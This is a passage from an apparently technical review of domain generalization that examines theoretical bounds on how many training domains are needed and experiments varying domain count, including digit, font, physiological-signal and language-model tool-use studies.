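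Wang and colleagues then let the learner have unlimited data from each of the $E$ training domains. For a class with VC dimension at least $m$, and $E$ at least as large as the VC dimension, they state that the excess error under the worst meta-distribution is at least

$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that they do not specify. The square root is the smaller of the two when $h$ is below $\sqrt{(m-1)/E}$, meaning that the domains are close to evenly split. In this harder regime, halving the excess error takes four times as many domains. In the easier regime, it takes twice as many.

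This is because each domain provides only one flip of each coin, no matter how many samples are drawn from it. Suppose creek beds are associated with coyotes at 55% of cameras. Identifying the majority with 95% confidence takes about 270 cameras. If the split is 52.5% to 47.5%, a wrong choice adds 5 percentage points of error instead of 10, but avoiding it with the same confidence takes about 1,080 cameras.

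The $1/\sqrt E$ rate is more secure than the rest of the formula. When $h = 1$, every domain has the same labels, so a learner that knows one domain completely should make no excess errors, yet the formula still gives a positive minimum excess error. The factor $m-1$ is also hard to justify in the setup as described, since full knowledge of a domain reveals the labels of all $m$ inputs at once. The rate doesn't depend on these details, because it follows from the coin-flipping argument. It also matches the rate at which the domain terms shrink in the upper bound of Li and colleagues.

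Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results on DomainBed to a shortage of domains, since none of its seven datasets has more than six. They may be right, and accuracy generally rose in their own experiments when they added domains. But the theorem doesn't show that six domains are too few for any particular dataset, because its lower bound has an unknown constant and is for the least favorable meta-distribution.

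### The domain shattering dimension

An average over domains can hide very uneven performance. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that a model with an average error of 25% could be perfect in three quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest. Li and colleagues account for this by adding a multiple of the standard deviation across domains to the average error. In at least 90% of new domains, the error is no more than the average plus three standard deviations. If the average is 20% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, this ceiling is 35%.

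Dwork and colleagues instead aim for uniform performance, meaning a classifier whose error is at most a fixed threshold $\tau$, such as 30%, in nearly all new domains. They mainly assume that some classifier in the class has error slightly below $\tau$ in every domain. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related.

The number of domains needed depends on a quantity called the *domain shattering dimension*. A class of classifiers shatters a set of domains with gap $\alpha$ if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some classifier in the class has error below $\tau-\alpha$ in all the domains on one side and above $\tau$ in all those on the other. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

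With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, shattering two hospitals takes four classifiers. One has less than 20% error at both hospitals, and another has more than 30% at both. A third has less than 20% at the first hospital and more than 30% at the second, and the fourth has the reverse. When a class can shatter many hospitals, good results at some of them are no evidence of good results at the others. If the class can shatter only a few, success at enough hospitals limits how badly the classifier can do at the next.

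Their learner is a variant of ERM. It estimates the error of every classifier in every training domain and picks the one whose worst domain is least bad:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\ \max_{d}\ \hat R_d(f).$$

If $G$ is the domain shattering dimension, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of new domains in which this classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{G\log^2 E + \log(1/\delta)}{E}.$$

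Apart from the logarithm, doubling the number of domains halves this share, which is a better rate than the square root in the previous theorems. The rates can differ because those theorems bound how far a classifier is from the best possible average, while this one bounds how often it misses a threshold that some classifier is known to beat comfortably. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the rate can't be much better in general, although it applies to a slightly stricter threshold and may require adding a few domains to the family.

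Ordinary ERM has no such guarantee. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier that has 30% error in every domain with one that has no errors in half the domains and 50% error in the other half. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose, as with the cue that holds at 90% of cameras. Either way, this theorem supports collecting more domains for a min-max learner, but not necessarily for pooled training.

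Dwork and colleagues prove that the domain shattering dimension of a class with VC dimension $V$ is $O(V\log(1/\alpha))$. The proof replaces each of $k$ shattered domains with a small sample on which every relevant classifier has nearly the same error as in the full domain. Shattering $k$ domains takes $2^k$ classifiers, and any two of them must disagree somewhere in the combined sample, so they label it in $2^k$ different ways. A classical result limits how many different labelings a class of VC dimension $V$ can produce on a sample of a given size, and this limits $k$. Any class that can be learned from finitely many examples can therefore also be learned from finitely many domains.

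The gap $\alpha$ is essential here. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, studied classifiers that may answer with several labels, such as "coyote or raccoon". They counted a domain as a success if, for every class, the answers included the true label often enough, and they left no gap between success and failure. For linear classifiers with two or more features and no restriction on the domains, the corresponding dimension is infinite, so success in the training domains does not guarantee success in other domains. This is consistent with the $\log(1/\alpha)$ in the other bound, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0, although the two papers also measure error differently.

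Tsibulsky and colleagues show that a finite number of domains is enough if the domains are restricted. They assume that the features within each class follow a normal distribution, whose center can move freely from domain to domain but whose shape can change only in scale. The number of domains that suffices then grows in proportion to the number of features and to the square of the number of classes.

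### Similar domains and diverse domains

The VC bound is an upper limit, and it is very large for a large neural network. The domain shattering dimension can be far smaller when the domains resemble each other. Dwork and colleagues define the distance between two domains as the largest difference in error between them for any classifier in the class, ignoring classifiers whose error is above the threshold in both. If every domain is within $\alpha/2$ of some domain on a list, the domain shattering dimension can't exceed the length of the list. If all hospitals are within $\alpha/2$ of one another, the list needs only one entry, and a single training hospital is enough.

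Two domains are close under this distance if no classifier under consideration is much more accurate on one than on the other, even if they look very different. For example, two scanners might produce images that anyone could tell apart and still count as nearly the same domain.

The number of training domains needed grows with the variety of domains a classifier may face, because a more varied family takes a longer list. A dataset builder chooses only the training domains, and for a given variety of test domains, training domains that are spread out cover the list faster than ones that are bunched together.

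*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) emphasizes this spread. According to Zheng's summary in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026), a large enough shift among the training domains brings the learned model close to one that relies on stable relationships, even if there are few domains. More domains help mainly because they tend to bring larger shifts. In an extreme case of the two-feature model, two equally large domains with opposite signs cancel the cue completely. Zheng notes that the result relies on a strong assumption that anything that can occur in one domain can also occur in the others. Hospitals with incompatible image formats would violate this assumption.

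Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, also relate the number of domains to how far apart they are. They describe each domain by the distribution of a network's internal representations. Their bound contains complexity terms and an allowance for examples, much like the one by Li and colleagues, but it has a new allowance for the luck of which domains turned up. By their concentration inequality, it is of the order of

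$$\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\,\ln(2/\delta)}{E\,K}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how far the most unusual domain departs from the average of all domains, and equals 1 when all domains are identical. $K$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the representation space, which must be positive, as on a sphere. Doubling $C-1$ doubles the number of domains needed to keep this term the same, and doubling $K$ halves that number.

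The bound is of limited use here, partly because it assumes that the same rule connects representations to labels in every domain. This excludes conflicting cues, which are the main reason for mixing domains. Curvature also depends on scale. Halving the radius of a sphere quadruples its curvature but leaves each point with the same neighbors, so comparing the curvatures of two spaces is meaningful only if the loss is equally sensitive to a movement of a given size in both. The accompanying experiments mostly agree with the theorem, but they can't show whether curvature itself is responsible.

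### How many examples each domain needs

Several of these results assume plentiful data in every domain. Someone with a fixed budget needs to know how thinly the data can be spread, and this is the subject of Zheng's paper. It derives a bound on average training loss, measured relative to the best classifier for each domain separately:

$$\epsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{\chi}{En}} + \frac{Q}{n}.$$

Here $\chi$ depends on the confidence level, and $Q$ depends on the VC dimension and on how noisy the labels are. Zheng solves this for $n$ and proposes that a domain has enough examples when

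$$n \ge \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2E} + \frac{Q}{\epsilon}.$$

Adding domains shrinks the first term but not the second. Zheng concludes that the number of examples per domain cannot be arbitrarily small.

Meeting the criterion guarantees a bound of at most $1.5\,\epsilon$, not the target $\epsilon$, because Zheng drops a positive term from the inequality that $n$ must satisfy to reach $\epsilon$. In Zheng's example, with a target of 0.1 and ten domains, the criterion requires about 142 examples per domain. That number gives a bound of 0.149, and reaching 0.1 takes about 275 examples per domain.

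The conclusion about a minimum doesn't follow either, because an upper bound can show that a number of examples is sufficient but not that it is necessary. In the earlier example of one photograph from each of 10,000 cameras, $n$ is 1 and learning still succeeds on average. The bound by Li and colleagues is consistent with this, since with $n = 1$ all its terms except the training error typically shrink to zero as domains are added.

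A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the pooled classifier's training loss is no higher than the average loss of classifiers fitted to each domain separately. It is actually no lower, because each separate classifier is the best one on its own domain's data. The two can be equal only if one classifier is best in every training domain. Suppose a classifier's only input is whether there is a creek bed. At half the cameras, a creek bed always means "coyote" and no creek bed always means "raccoon", while at the other half the labels are reversed. The best rule for each camera makes no errors, but any single rule is wrong half the time on average, however large $E$ and $n$ become, even though the stated bound would approach zero.

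For a fixed total of $En$ examples, Zheng's bound also favors fewer domains, because its first term stays constant while its second grows as $n$ falls. The bound by Li and colleagues favors more domains. They differ mostly because Zheng's bound is about fitting the training domains, while Li and colleagues' is about performance on new domains, which is what matters for OOD accuracy.

### Invariant risk minimization

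The bounds so far make few assumptions about what changes between domains. If the changes have a known structure, a learner can use it, and the required number of domains may be very different. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the best-known attempt. It looks for a representation of the data, $\Phi$, such that the same classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in every training domain:

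$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_d R_d(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

A model trained with ERM would use a background cue that helps on average. IRM is supposed to prevent this, because the best way to use the background differs between cameras.

Two training domains can be too few for IRM to discard domain-specific cues. Suppose images have two such cues, the background and the tint, with equal noise. At the first camera the background has strength 1 and the tint has strength 0, and at the second the strengths are swapped. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has strength 1 at both cameras, so IRM cannot distinguish it from a core feature. Using the sum also lowers the loss, so IRM keeps it. At a new camera where both strengths are −1, the sum points to the wrong label.

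A third camera at which both cues have strength 1 reveals the problem, because the sum has strength 2 there. No other combination of the two cues has the same strength at all three cameras. In general, requiring a combination of $s$ cues to have equal strength in $E$ domains imposes $E-1$ equations on its $s$ weights. Ruling out every combination therefore takes at least $s+1$ domains, and that many are normally enough.

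In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that, for a linear model with normally distributed features, IRM can fail unless the number of domains exceeds the number of spurious features. A photograph might contain thousands of features that vary by camera, so this requirement is hard to meet. They also showed that outside the linear case, a classifier can come very close to satisfying IRM's condition in training and still behave like one trained with ERM in test domains unlike the training ones.

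Later methods need fewer domains in similar models. In *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021), Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues give an algorithm for which the number of domains needed grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. They prove that neither ERM nor IRM can achieve this in their model. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) presents a method that compares how features vary together in different domains and needs only a constant number of domains. These improvements depend on the assumed structure. Li and colleagues likewise argue that causal methods in general may converge much faster than ERM, but only on problems that fit the methods' assumptions.

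Having enough domains by this count doesn't ensure success in practice. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits with artificial coloring. The color agrees with the label about 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. With one spurious feature and two training domains, the linear theory would allow IRM to succeed. But Wang, Wu and Zhang report that the best algorithm in DomainBed did no better than guessing. Because the two training domains differ only slightly, it is hard to detect from finite data that the color is unstable, and easy for a flexible network to rely on color anyway.

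### How far the theorems apply

The bounds on new-domain error by Li, Dwork, Tsibulsky and the two Wang groups assume that training and test domains are independent draws from one meta-distribution. Dwork and colleagues say they were inspired by the problem of carrying research from well-funded medical institutions to remote communities. Their guarantee would cover a remote clinic if the training hospitals were a random sample of all hospitals and clinics. If the training hospitals are all large research hospitals, the guarantee covers only other large research hospitals, however many take part. Zheng's bound makes this limitation explicit with a term for the average distance between the training and test distributions. Adding domains reduces that term only if the new ones are closer to the test domains.

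The bounds also describe worst cases. The upper bounds must hold for the least favorable meta-distribution, so they may greatly overstate what a real collection of hospitals requires. The lower bounds show that some families of domains are hard, but they don't establish whether cameras or scanners are among them. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their dimension is generally difficult to compute, so there is no direct way to tell where a given problem falls between the extremes.

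These theorems describe how well a classifier performs rather than how its performance changes during training, but they do place some limit on distributional overfitting. The bound by Li and colleagues holds for every classifier in the class at once, so it covers each intermediate stage of training as well as the end. If training error and new-domain error never differ by more than $g$, then new-domain error can't rise by more than $2g$ while training error is falling or flat. More domains make $g$ smaller. Accuracy on new domains can still decline within that limit. With $g = 0.18$, for example, a network's training error could fall from 10% to 2% while its error on new domains rose from 12% to 19%. For large networks and a handful of domains, $g$ is usually greater than 1, and the theorem then permits any training curve.

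## Experiments that vary the number of training domains

The theorems do not establish how many domains a real problem needs. Researchers can test this directly by training a model on a few domains, training again on more, and comparing accuracy on a domain that neither run included. In most published experiments of this kind, the training set also grows with each added domain, so the extra data could explain part or all of a gain. Only a few comparisons keep the training set the same size, and their results conflict.

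### Colored and rotated digits

Wang, Wu and Zhang generated up to 192 training domains from one collection of handwritten digits. In their version of ColoredMNIST, the classifier has to distinguish digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Each image also has one of two colors, and the domain determines how often the color agrees with the label. They drew this rate at random between 0 and 100% for each training domain. In the test domain it is 50%, so color doesn't help predict the label and the highest possible expected accuracy is 75%.

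The experiment covered nine algorithms with default settings, and each run was repeated five times. The table shows test accuracy for ERM and invariant risk minimization (IRM) with 7,000 images per domain.

| Training domains | Training images | ERM | IRM | Ideal pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28,000 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 70,000 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 74.9% |
| 30 | 210,000 | 73.3% | 71.1% | 75.0% |
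| 96 | 672,000 | 74.3% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| 192 | 1,344,000 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 75.0% |

The last column is calculated for a classifier that is given the exact rates at which color and shape agree with the label in the pooled data, but treats all domains alike. It follows color only if color predicts the label better than shape does on average over the training domains, meaning that color agrees with the label more than 75% or less than 25% of the time. With four random domains, this happens in one draw out of twelve, and accuracy in the test domain is then 50%. With ten domains, it happens about once in 200 draws.

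So by ten domains, the conflict between them should have removed nearly all of the reason to use color. ERM's later climb from 72.3% to 74.4% probably has another cause, and the obvious candidate is the growth of the training set from 70,000 images to 1.3 million. A network trained on few images, many of them mislabeled, tends to fit some of the wrong labels. The calculation does not prove this explanation, because color is easier to learn than shape and a real network may rely on it more than the ideal classifier would.

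The rate of improvement also doesn't show whether the gain comes from more domains or more images. Between 10 and 192 domains, ERM's shortfall from 75% shrinks from 2.7 to 0.6 points, a little more than a factor of four. That is close to the 4.4 that a $1/\sqrt E$ rate would give, but a $1/\sqrt{\text{images}}$ rate would give the same factor, because the number of images grew in the same proportion as the number of domains. The original collection also has only 70,000 digits, so the images added beyond ten domains must repeat the same handwriting in new colors.

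Wang, Wu and Zhang varied the number of images per domain from 1,000 to 20,000 for ERM and IRM. Accuracy rose with the number of domains when each domain had at least 2,000 images. It also rose overall with 1,000 images per domain, but with large fluctuations. These runs could be used to compare training sets of the same total size, such as ten domains of 2,000 images and twenty of 1,000, but they do not make this comparison, and they ran each setting only once.

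The test domain is also easy. Its rate of 50% is in the middle of the training range, and a classifier that relied entirely on color would still be right half the time. In the usual version of ColoredMNIST, the same classifier would be right only 10% of the time.

The companion experiment, RotatedMNIST, has the same feature in a stronger form. Each domain contains digits rotated by a fixed angle. The test angle is 45 degrees, and the training angles are random draws between 0 and 90. With four training domains, the nearest training angle is on average 9 degrees from the test angle, but with 192 it is only about a quarter of a degree away, so the test domain is hardly new. Accuracy rose with the number of domains for almost every algorithm, as we would expect when the training domains get closer to the test domain. IRM's accuracy fell slightly beyond 100 domains, which Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute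 to too few images per domain or to chance.

More domains also made the choice of algorithm less important. Among the six algorithms with ColoredMNIST results in the main paper, the best beat the worst by 12 points with four domains and by less than 2 with 192. ERM was within half a point of the best in both cases.

### Photographs, drawings and street numbers

Researchers can create as many artificial domains as they want, but datasets of real images usually have only a few. PACS, a standard benchmark, has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home has about 15,500 pictures of 65 kinds of household and office object, also in four styles. Digits-DG combines four collections of digits that differ in font, color and background.

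Wang, Bai and colleagues, who derived the curvature bound, used all three to check whether training on more domains reduces error. They trained ResNet-18, a small pretrained image network, on one, two or three of the four domains and tested it on a domain left out of training. In most cases, adding training domains reduced the error gap, which they define as test error in the new domain minus average training error in the training domains.

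The gap between training and test error can shrink just because training error rises. Pooled training can plausibly raise training error, because one set of weights has to fit several styles. If training error stayed close to zero throughout, the gap would be nearly equal to test error, and a smaller gap would mean lower test error.

In this comparison, training on more domains also means training on more images. When photographs are the test domain, a single PACS source domain has between 2,048 and 3,929 images, while the three together have 8,321. The makeup of the smaller sets also depends on chance, because the experimenters chose the one or two source domains at random.

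A further configuration has six sources, but only three are real. A method called MixStyle produces the other three by blending the styles of two real domains. It represents style by simple statistics of the network's internal features. Unlike the earlier steps, this one adds no new images, and it introduces no style from outside the existing domains, so it is closer to data augmentation than to adding three real domains.

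Two test domains did not follow the pattern. Results on PACS photographs fluctuated with no clear trend, and the number of sources made less difference on Office-Home clip art than elsewhere. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that photographs resemble one of the training styles so closely that any source is enough, and that the other styles cover clip art poorly. Pretraining may also explain the photograph result. Networks like this one are usually pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and if this one was, photographs would be the closest of the four domains to its pretraining data.

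### Added domains that lower accuracy

When an experiment adds domains without holding the total amount of training data fixed, a rise in accuracy could come from the added domains or the added data. A fall is easier to interpret, because more data would normally help. A negative result from such an experiment is therefore stronger evidence than a positive one.

In *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) tested ERM and seventeen specialized methods on DomainNet, a collection of 586,575 pictures in six styles, with sketches as the test domain. One series of runs started with paintings and quick drawings, and another with clip art and infographics. Each series added the remaining styles one at a time until it included all five training styles. In both series, some of the specialized methods became less accurate as domains were added.

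Zhang and colleagues' other experiment is more revealing, because they knew how close each added domain was to the test domain. The task was to recognize 100 Chinese characters in the handwriting of 720 people after training only on computer fonts. The fonts formed three domains of about 9,300 images each: standard fonts, distorted fonts and fonts that imitate handwriting. They trained on each pair of domains and then added the third.

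Adding the handwriting-style fonts improved all eighteen methods. Adding the standard or the distorted fonts, which look quite different from real handwriting, made some methods, including ERM, less accurate on handwriting, even though the training set was 50% larger and had one more domain.

Accuracy may fall because adding the third domain cuts the share of handwriting-style images from a half to a third, so ERM gives them less weight. Adding the new fonts while keeping the handwriting-style share at a half would test this. If accuracy no longer fell, the changed proportions would be the cause of the drop, not the new fonts.

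In the same dataset's original grayscale images, the strokes of computer fonts have nearly uniform brightness, while those of scanned handwriting are uneven. A model trained only on fonts can rely on that uniformity, and adding more font domains would not correct this. After training on all three font domains, ERM recognized only 16.4% of the handwritten characters. When Zhang and colleagues converted every image to pure black and white, accuracy rose to 60.6%.

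The results on fonts did not reveal this problem. With grayscale images, a classifier trained on any two font domains was at least 90% accurate on the third. All three domains had uniform strokes, so the network could rely on them without being penalized in training. More sets of computer fonts would have had the same flaw. Leave-one-domain-out validation, which tests on a held-out training domain, could not reveal the problem either.

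Zhang and colleagues also compared the three pairs of font domains. This comparison varies which domains are in the training set, not how many, and the training sets are nearly the same size, at about 18,700 images each. The ranking of the methods on handwriting changed depending on which pair they were trained on, while the rankings on DomainNet were mostly stable. A benchmark with one fixed set of training domains can therefore be misleading about which method is best, at least for characters.

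### A size-matched test on physiological signals

Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2026), in *REVELIO*, ran one of the few experiments designed to separate the effect of the number of domains from that of the amount of data. They trained a network to estimate, from 40 seconds of bodily signals at a time, whether a task was placing a low or a high load on a person. The signals were recordings of 83 people's heart activity, breathing, skin, muscles and eyes during four activities, each treated as a domain: a laboratory memory test, a driving simulator and two video games, *Overcooked! 2* and *Hogwarts Legacy*.

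They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen high-load stretch above a randomly chosen low-load one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares training on the test activity with training on the other three activities. In both cases, the training data includes no one from the test data.

| Test activity | Trained on the same activity | Trained on the other three |
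|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Training on three activities kept the losses moderate on the memory test and the games, but not on driving. The network scored 0.41 on driving, which means that it rated easy stretches as harder than difficult ones more often than not. Its stated confidence also differed from its actual accuracy by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.07 for the network trained on driving.

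To isolate the effect of diversity, Oppelt and colleagues compared three activities with one at equal size. For each test activity, they trained one network on each of the other activities alone. They then trained on a mixture of all three, cut down to the same number of low-load and high-load examples as the single activity. With four test activities, three single sources for each and two sizes of network, this makes 24 comparisons, and driving accounts for most of the large differences:

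| Comparison at equal size | Effect of mixing on AUROC | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving is the single source | +0.25 to +0.51 | 6 of 6 |
| Driving is the test activity | −0.10 to −0.17 | 4 of 6 |
| Driving is neither | +0.02 to +0.03 on average | 2 of 12 |

The large gains in the first row come from replacing part of a source that transfers very badly. For monitoring video-game players, a mixture containing some driving data is far better than driving data alone. Mixing therefore helps anyone who can't tell beforehand which source is the bad one. But these gains don't show that the network learned anything from the mixture that it could not have learned from a good single source. Compared with the best single source for each activity, the mixture was significantly better in only one of eight comparisons.

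Adding data from the same three activities, by going from the reduced mixture to the full one, changed AUROC by an average of only 0.004. So a shortage of examples does not explain the weak results, and neither more domains nor more data reliably improved them.

The results for the separate signals suggest why driving is different. A network given only pupil size reached 0.80 on the memory test and 0.78 to 0.85 on the games, but 0.64 on driving. One given only eye movement reached 0.83 on driving, but 0.64 and 0.67 on the games. Training on the other three activities therefore favors a signal that is weak in driving. This explains a poor score but not one below 0.5, because that requires at least one cue to point the opposite way, as the creek bed does at a reversed camera. The labels also differ in meaning. In driving and *Hogwarts Legacy*, all the low-load examples are periods of rest,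 while in the memory test and *Overcooked! 2* they include easy versions of the task.

Results from the same project were far better when the training data included the test activity. A network trained on all four activities scored 0.85 on driving by new people, close to the 0.88 in the table, and it beat the average single-source network in six of seven evaluations. The network generalized to new people, but this result alone would overstate how well diverse training generalizes, because removing driving from the training data pushed the score below chance.

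The results also depend on whether a domain means a single game or a whole study. The driving and gaming data came from two studies run at different times, with different set-ups and mostly different participants. Leaving *Overcooked! 2* out of training reduced the score on that game from 0.78 to 0.72, while leaving out the whole gaming study reduced it to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the apparent transfer between games depended on data from the same study.

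The memory test makes this clearer because both studies included it. When Oppelt and colleagues trained on one study and tested on the other, AUROC on the memory test fell by 0.09 to 0.22. They also examined networks trained on all the data, and found that a simple classifier could use the networks' internal features to identify which study a memory-test recording came from, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81. The networks had thus kept information that would allow them to apply a different rule to each study, though this does not show that they did so.

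### Tool use in language models

The most favorable size-matched result comes from language models that use tools such as web search, database queries and calculators. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built training tasks for such models from 373 real tools. Their procedure runs the tools first and then writes a question whose answer is in the output, which guarantees that the tools can answer it. A larger model solves the tasks, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, learns from the solutions.

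A domain here is a subject area with its own tools. Chen and colleagues trained models on 12,000 solutions each, drawn from finance alone, from finance and medicine, from those two plus biology, or from all three plus academic research. They tested each model on nine benchmarks made by others, one of which has two parts, giving ten scores. The average score was 21.9 with one domain, 26.7 with two, 28.4 with three and 29.9 with four. The untrained model averaged 14.2.

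As in the two-feature model, the first addition brought the largest gain. Most scores on finance questions rose too, although finance now made up a smaller share of the training data. The Finance Agent Benchmark score, for example, rose from 14.0 to 18.0. Dilution, which might explain the results on Chinese characters, would have had the opposite effect.

Chen and colleagues also increased the amount of finance data alone, so the effects of diversity and quantity can be compared. The figures are again averages of the ten scores.

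| Domains | 12,000 solutions | 48,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Finance only | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| All four | 29.9 | 31.8 |

Training on four domains instead of one added 8.0 points with the smaller training set and 4.8 with the larger. Using four times as much data added 5.1 points with one domain and 1.9 with four. The smaller training set with four domains also beat the larger one with finance only. Domain diversity and data quantity both helped, and each helped less when the other was already high.

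The paper's headline claim, that diversity beats quantity even with a quarter of the data, rests on a less controlled comparison. Its quantity condition uses research questions that a model can answer with two tools, one for searching the web and one for browsing it. Increasing the number of questions from 12,000 to 48,000 raised the average score only from 21.5 to 22.7. Training also hurt performance on some tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, the model scored 10.8 before training and 4.2 after training on the larger set. The quantity condition differs from the four-domain condition in tasks and tools as well as size, so the finance-only row is the better reference.

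The table may also understate what four times as much data could do with longer training, because every model in these comparisons trained for 300 steps. If the batch size was 64, as it was for the main model, each run processed 19,200 solutions. A run on 12,000 solutions would then have used each one about 1.6 times, while a run on 48,000 would have used fewer than half of them. Comparisons within a column don't have this problem, because both entries have the same number of steps and the same dataset size.

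Some of the tests are also closer to the training data than others. One benchmark, MedAgentBench, covers medicine, and its score rose from 38.8 to 43.6 when Chen and colleagues added medicine to the training domains. They also gave the question-writing model sample questions from existing benchmarks, including three of the nine tests (GAIA, HLE and BrowseComp), so that it could imitate their form. Every condition probably shared this advantage, so it doesn't necessarily explain the differences between them, but it makes those three tests closer to the training data than "out-of-distribution" suggests.

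The gain was smallest on the tests least like the training domains. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, training on four domains raised the score from 32.0 to 50.5. The score rose only from 10.9 to 12.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which requires editing code in a live software project, and from 0.9 to 2.9 on Toolathlon, where models work with hundreds of unfamiliar tools.

The size-matched series added the domains in only one order, starting with finance. A separate set of runs covered all the possible orders, but each added domain also added 12,000 solutions to the training data. In these runs, models trained on a single domain had similar averages, from 20.2 for biology to 22.6 for academic research, so finance was not an unusually weak place to start. These averages are slightly different from the one used in the size-matched series.

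### Why some experiments find a gain and others don't

The table includes the experiments from earlier sections that varied the number of domains. "Size-matched" refers to the comparison that produced the result in the last column.

| Study | Domains varied | Size-matched | Effect on new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues | 1 to 10 cameras | Roughly | No clear gain beyond two |
| Shankar and colleagues | 40 to about 1,000 speakers | No | Higher accuracy |
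| Parascandolo and colleagues | 32 to 1,024 synthetic domains | No | Near chance at 32, success at 1,024 |
| Raventós and colleagues | Number of linear rules | Yes | Better on new rules above about 64 |
| Wang, Wu and Zhang | 2 to 192 colorings or rotations | No | Higher accuracy, mostly from the first ten |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | 1 to 3 picture or digit collections, plus 3 blends | No | Smaller error gap, with two exceptions |
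| Zhang and colleagues | 2 to 5 picture styles, 2 or 3 font families | No | Gain or loss, depending on the method and the added domain |
| Oppelt and colleagues | 1 or 3 activities | Yes | Gain over a bad source, loss on driving, otherwise little change |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 to 4 subject areas | Yes | Higher scores |

Whether a study held the amount of data constant does not by itself explain why some studies found gains and others did not. Raventós and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found gains with the amount of data held constant, while Zhang and colleagues found losses even though the amount of data increased.

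How the added domains relate to the test domain explains more of the pattern. The colored and rotated digits are the most favorable case because the test domain lies within the range the training domains are drawn from, and adding domains fills in that range. Handwriting-style fonts helped with handwriting because they resemble it. Driving is unlike the memory test and the two games, and mixing those three made results worse. The language-model results fit this explanation less well, because finance and biology tools don't look like the tools in the tests. The domains may instead share a general skill, such as choosing a tool from a long list and combining several results. Chen and colleagues report that their training solutions contain many more distinct sequences of tool calls than the search-only data, which is consistent with a shared skill but doesn't rule out other explanations.

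The choice of baseline matters nearly as much. A mixture of three sources usually beats the worst of them and often beats their average, but in the task-load experiment it rarely beat the best. In the size-matched series, Chen and colleagues compared their mixtures with only one single domain, finance. Single domains scored about the same in their other runs, so a better choice of domain would probably not have closed an 8-point gap. For someone deciding where to collect data, the relevant baseline depends on whether they can know in advance which source will transfer best.

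The gain from adding domains also depends on how many the experiment starts with. In the digit and language-model experiments, most of the gain came from the first few added domains, as the two-feature model predicts for cues that vary at random. An experiment that starts at fifty domains may therefore find little gain even if going from one to ten would have helped a great deal. The ten-camera experiment by Beery and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this pattern, since performance at new locations was already stable after two cameras.

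The three size-matched experiments with real data use at most ten domains, and two of them stop at three or four. They therefore provide little evidence on whether fifty hospitals are better than ten for a fixed number of scans. All nine studies also mainly compare models from the end of training or a selected checkpoint, so they provide evidence about OOD accuracy but don't show whether more domains prevent distributional overfitting.

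## Out-of-distribution accuracy over the course of training

To find out whether OOD accuracy falls during training, researchers have to test the same model repeatedly as it trains. In some experiments that did this, OOD accuracy fell. In others it leveled off, or kept rising long after ID accuracy had stopped improving. Very few of these experiments also varied the number of training domains, so the evidence that distributional overfitting happens is much stronger than the evidence that diverse data prevents it.

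### Why the curve can fall or rise

The two-feature model, with its noisy muzzle and clearer background, can produce both kinds of curve. Suppose training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the squared error. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label, which is 1 for the muzzle and $b$ for the background. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ therefore starts at $b$, and it moves steadily toward its final value of

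$$\frac{b}{1.25-b^2}.$$

When $b$ is above 0.5, the final ratio is larger than the starting one, and the classifier relies more and more on the background as training continues. The table compares accuracy after the first small step with accuracy at the end of training.

| Training cameras | $b$ | ID accuracy, start | ID accuracy, end | Reversed domain, start | Reversed domain, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
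| 1 | 1 | 96.3% | 98.7% | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| 4, random signs | 0.5 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 25, random signs | 0.2 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Many, cue holds at 90% | 0.8 | 91.5% | 91.6% | 57.4% | 39.7% |

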